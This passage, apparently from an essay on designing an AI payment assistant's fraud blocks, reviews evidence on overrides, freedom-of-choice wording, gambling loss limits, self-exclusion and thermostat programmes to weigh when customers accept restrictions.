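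Everyone then chose how to make ten more predictions. Of those who had been able to adjust the model, 30% chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it that way. Having a way out may have made people more willing to use the model without one. But those who had been forced to use the model had made no predictions themselves, so they had not seen how inaccurate their own could be.

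Being able to adjust predictions makes people more likely to use them, whether they come from a person or an algorithm. When Dietvorst and colleagues let participants adjust another person's predictions by 5 percentiles, use of those predictions rose from 21% to 41%. The same right raised use of an algorithm's predictions from 46% to 69%.

A block on a transfer is all or nothing, so a customer cannot adjust it by two percentiles. But a company could let customers choose the length of a delay, or name a few people the assistant should never stop them from paying. If these results carry over, these small choices could make the assistant much more acceptable. They could also let a company win acceptance by offering choices that don't affect anything customers care about.

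### Control compared with information

*Controllable Complementarity* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2025) tested whether people want control over an AI or just want to know what it will do. In the study, 116 people played a cooking game with an AI partner. In some rounds, players told the partner which jobs to favour or avoid. In other rounds, they could see its settings but not change them, or could not see them at all.

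After accounting for the team's score, players found a partner with visible settings more predictable than one with hidden settings, but not significantly more effective or enjoyable. They rated a partner they could control higher than the hidden-settings partner on all three measures, and were most likely to choose it for the final round. By analogy, an explanation might make a payment assistant's blocks easier to predict without making customers like the assistant more.

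Giving people control also raises their expectations. When the AI partner seemed to ignore its settings, players' ratings of how effective and enjoyable it was fell further if they had chosen the settings themselves. A bank that offers an override should therefore make sure the override works. The experiment shows that people like control, but it didn't test whether control makes a restriction acceptable, because the AI partner took nothing away from the player.

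### Telling people they are free to refuse

A simpler approach is to remind people of a freedom they already have. Guéguen and Pascual (2000), in *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance*, had helpers ask 80 people in a shopping mall for bus money. When simply asked, 10% gave money, but 47.5% did when the helper added that they were free to accept or refuse.

Later results are much weaker. Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of 42 studies found that the wording worked for most kinds of request, but the average correlation was only 0.13, according to *Operationalizations of the “but you are free” technique with the word liberty* (2015). If about half of people would agree to a request, a correlation of that size means the wording raises agreement by roughly 13 percentage points, compared with 37.5 in the original experiment.

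Even this may be too high. Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique*, combined 52 experiments with 19,528 participants and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Only seven studies had a low risk of bias, and their average was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. The wording may therefore have no effect or a moderate one. Pascual, a co-author, helped introduce the technique, so these findings don't come only from its critics.

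According to reactance theory, the wording might work because a request puts pressure on people and the reminder relieves it. To test this, the 2015 paper had women ask strangers for money while wearing a T-shirt with the French word for "liberty" on it. About 62% of people gave, compared with 33% when the shirt was blank. The paper argues that politeness can't explain this, because the word was not part of the request. But 45% gave when the word was scrambled, which was not clearly different from either result. A badge showing the Statue of Liberty had no effect, and nobody measured reactance.

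A payment assistant could honestly use this wording in a warning, by telling customers that they are free to send the money but that the recipient's account is a week old. The wording would be false if the assistant had blocked the payment outright. Criminals can use it too. In *Free to Say No* (2017), telling people to feel free to refuse made them more willing to lend a stranger their phone, and it might work just as well for someone asking for a bank transfer.

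### Loss limits that everyone must accept

Gambling provides evidence from people with real money at stake. They can ask for protection, gamble under protections that the law imposes on everyone, or gamble somewhere else.

In Norway, customers of the state-owned gambling company, Norsk Tipping, must set a limit on their monthly losses before they play. They choose the amount, up to a ceiling of 20,000 kroner (about $2,000) for people aged 25 or over. Norsk Tipping (2025) announced lower ceilings of 3,000 kroner for people aged 20 or 21 and 5,000 kroner for those aged 22 to 24. It also reported that the average limit people set was 3,600 kroner. Many adults would therefore reach their own limit long before the ceiling.

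Most customers seem to accept this. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) cites a survey of 2,352 Norsk Tipping customers, carried out soon after the ceiling took effect. Four-fifths viewed the ceiling positively, and very few said they gambled elsewhere after reaching their limits.

Their own study concerns Germany, which in 2021 limited each person's deposits to €1,000 a month across all licensed operators. Of 1,000 customers of an online slots company, 62% felt positive about the limit and 21% negative. Those who disliked it had deposited more in the previous month. Similarly, people minded the seat belt interlock most if they did not usually wear a belt.

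Some German players also looked for a way round the limit. Of the 605 who said they had reached it, 42% said they continued to gamble. But the company's records show that only 76 of the 1,000 had ever deposited €1,000 in a month. Some of the others who reported reaching the limit may have used several operators, or confused the legal limit with a lower one they had set themselves. The company also surveyed only people still logging in, so it missed anyone who had left because of the limit.

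### Why few people volunteer

When limits are voluntary, few people set them. Auer and Griffiths cite two studies of the gambling company Kindred, in which 1.3% of customers set a limit over three months and 8% over six months.

People can also ask to be barred from gambling, which is called self-exclusion. Sweden has had a national register for this since 2019. *Gambling Despite Nationwide Self-Exclusion* (Håkansson and Widinghoff, 2020) reports that 7% of 997 online gamblers surveyed had excluded themselves at some point. *Self-exclusion and breaching of self-exclusion from gambling* (Håkansson and Komzia, 2023) gives a figure of 9% among 1,505 people who had gambled in the past year.

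These numbers may partly reflect how hard the protection is to find. In November 2025, Norsk Tipping made its pause and self-exclusion functions easier to see, after the Norwegian gambling regulator, Lotteritilsynet, criticised the old design. The regulator's annual report, *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026), says that the number of people excluding themselves from all games then tripled. It also says that exclusions from the company's online casino rose by 350%, and that few people reversed their decision. A bank that found only 2% of its customers had turned on fraud blocks should check whether the rest knew they could.

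Asking people directly may help too. Norsk Tipping made some high-risk players who had ignored its phone calls complete a short module about their spending before they could play again. The company left it to them to decide whether to change their loss limits, and according to Lotteritilsynet, some then changed or locked them.

But a limit that people choose themselves may not protect them. Auer and Griffiths describe a randomised trial in which the Finnish operator PAF prompted customers to set a deposit limit of any size. Prompted customers were more likely to set a limit, but they lost as much money as customers who received no prompt. People can protect their sense of freedom by choosing a limit so high that it never stops them.

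### People who evade their own restrictions

Many people get around self-exclusion from gambling, even though it should be the easiest restriction to accept because they asked for it. *A Longitudinal Study of Gambling Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic in Sweden* reports that 61% of the self-excluded people in its sample had gambled by the follow-up survey. It cites another study in which the figure was 38%. *Self-exclusion from gambling*, a critical review, describes a survey of people who had signed up for lifetime exclusion about six years earlier on average. Only 13% had not gambled since.

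These people did not necessarily resent the restriction they evaded, since someone with an addiction may be glad of a barrier and still get around it. But their earlier consent did not stop them from wanting the option back. Håkansson and Komzia note that when people break their exclusion, they usually do so on websites the system does not cover.

Norway has made foreign gambling sites harder to use by banning payments to unlicensed operators and blocking 238 sites. In the regulator's quarterly surveys, the share of adults who gambled on foreign sites fell from 3.8% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025, though a separate set of surveys found almost no change. The loss limits have clearly not driven most Norwegians to foreign sites, but this may be partly because switching is difficult.

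The few who use foreign sites seem to gamble heavily. Lotteritilsynet estimates that foreign companies take about 31% of the revenue from sports, casino and horse betting. In 2025, Norway's gambling helpline had 422 first-time conversations mainly about online casinos. Only foreign operators came up in 273 of these, and only Norsk Tipping in 15. This suggests that many of the people who most need a limit gamble where it does not apply, though the limits may not have pushed them abroad, since they may have started there.

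Switching is easier in most other countries. *Limit-setting in online gambling*, a review of 30 European countries, found that only Germany has limits that follow a person from one operator to another, although state monopolies have much the same effect in Norway and Finland. A restriction set by one AI company is about as easy to escape as an ordinary operator's limit.

### When the thermostat stopped responding

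Gamblers who exclude themselves know that they will later want to gamble, but people who let an energy company adjust their thermostats may not expect to mind. Two American programmes show what can happen when they do mind.

In June 2021, when Texas was short of electricity during hot weather, a programme called Smart Savers Texas raised the temperature on its customers' thermostats. The Houston television station KHOU reported that customers had agreed to this in exchange for entry into a prize draw. The increase could be up to four degrees, and customers could opt out of any adjustment. One man whose family woke up in a hot house left the programme once he found out why.

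On 30 August 2022, about 22,000 Xcel Energy customers in Colorado could not change their thermostats for hours after the company declared an energy emergency. They had joined a similar programme for a $100 credit and $25 a year, and could normally override an adjustment. According to the Denver7 television station, this was the first time in the programme's six years that customers had no override. Xcel replied that they had chosen to join.

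Dozens of people complained on social media, some reporting indoor temperatures of up to 88°F. They were well under 1% of those affected, but many others may have been out, or annoyed without posting about it. Neither programme seems to have published how many customers then left. The adjustments protected the electricity grid rather than the customers, so they were not paternalistic.

The two cases point to different weaknesses in advance consent. Customers in Texas had an override, but it was little use to those who did not know the programme was adjusting their thermostat. People often accept terms without reading them, and many participants in nudge experiments missed even a short disclosure. Customers in Colorado had become used to a restriction they could override, but they lost that option on a hot day, when they most wanted it.

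If a bank let customers override its blocks and later removed the override, it might still keep most of those customers. Burger and Caputo (2015) review research on the low-ball, a sales tactic in which a customer agrees to a price and the seller then raises it. When the tactic works, more people accept the higher price than if they had heard it at the start. Similarly, the customers who stayed with the bank would not necessarily have agreed to a block with no override in the first place.

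### What an override gives up

An override can appeal most to the people the restriction is meant to protect. Norsk Rikstoto, which runs horse betting in Norway, lets customers add their winnings from the past year to their loss limit. Lotteritilsynet reports that 97% of Rikstoto's high-risk customers have turned this on, and warns that it lets them keep betting heavily for a long time. Low-risk customers may use the feature just as often, but it would harm them less.

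Fraud poses the same problem, because a fraudster can talk the victim through the override. In the earlier example, a payment assistant stopped 90 frauds and about 1,000 honest payments in every million transfers. Suppose that 95% of the honest customers and 40% of the fraud victims would use an override. It would release 950 honest payments and 36 fraudulent ones. The override would do more harm than good if the average fraud harmed its victim more than about 26 times as much as a blocked payment harmed an honest customer. Losing one's savings is probably far worse than that, but a small fraud might not reach the threshold.

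This comparison does not account for resistance. If a hard block made enough customers move to a bank with no protection, the override could prevent more fraud overall, despite the 36 cases it let through. Speed assistance involves a similar trade-off between a firm limit and one that people will keep.

Gambling companies often let customers lower a gambling limit at once but make them wait before raising it. A payment assistant could likewise let customers turn on blocks immediately but make them wait a day to turn them off. Customers could still opt out, but a fraudster on the phone could not get them to remove a block during the call. The wait would also delay customers with urgent bills, so the bank would need staff who could release a payment sooner.

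Such a delay puts the person's earlier decision ahead of what they want now. This is easier to justify for a gambler who asked to be stopped than for a bank customer who accepted the terms while opening an account, because the gambler foresaw wanting to go back on the decision and the customer probably did not. A bank could narrow the difference by asking customers, when they sign up, what the assistant should do if they later insist on sending the money.
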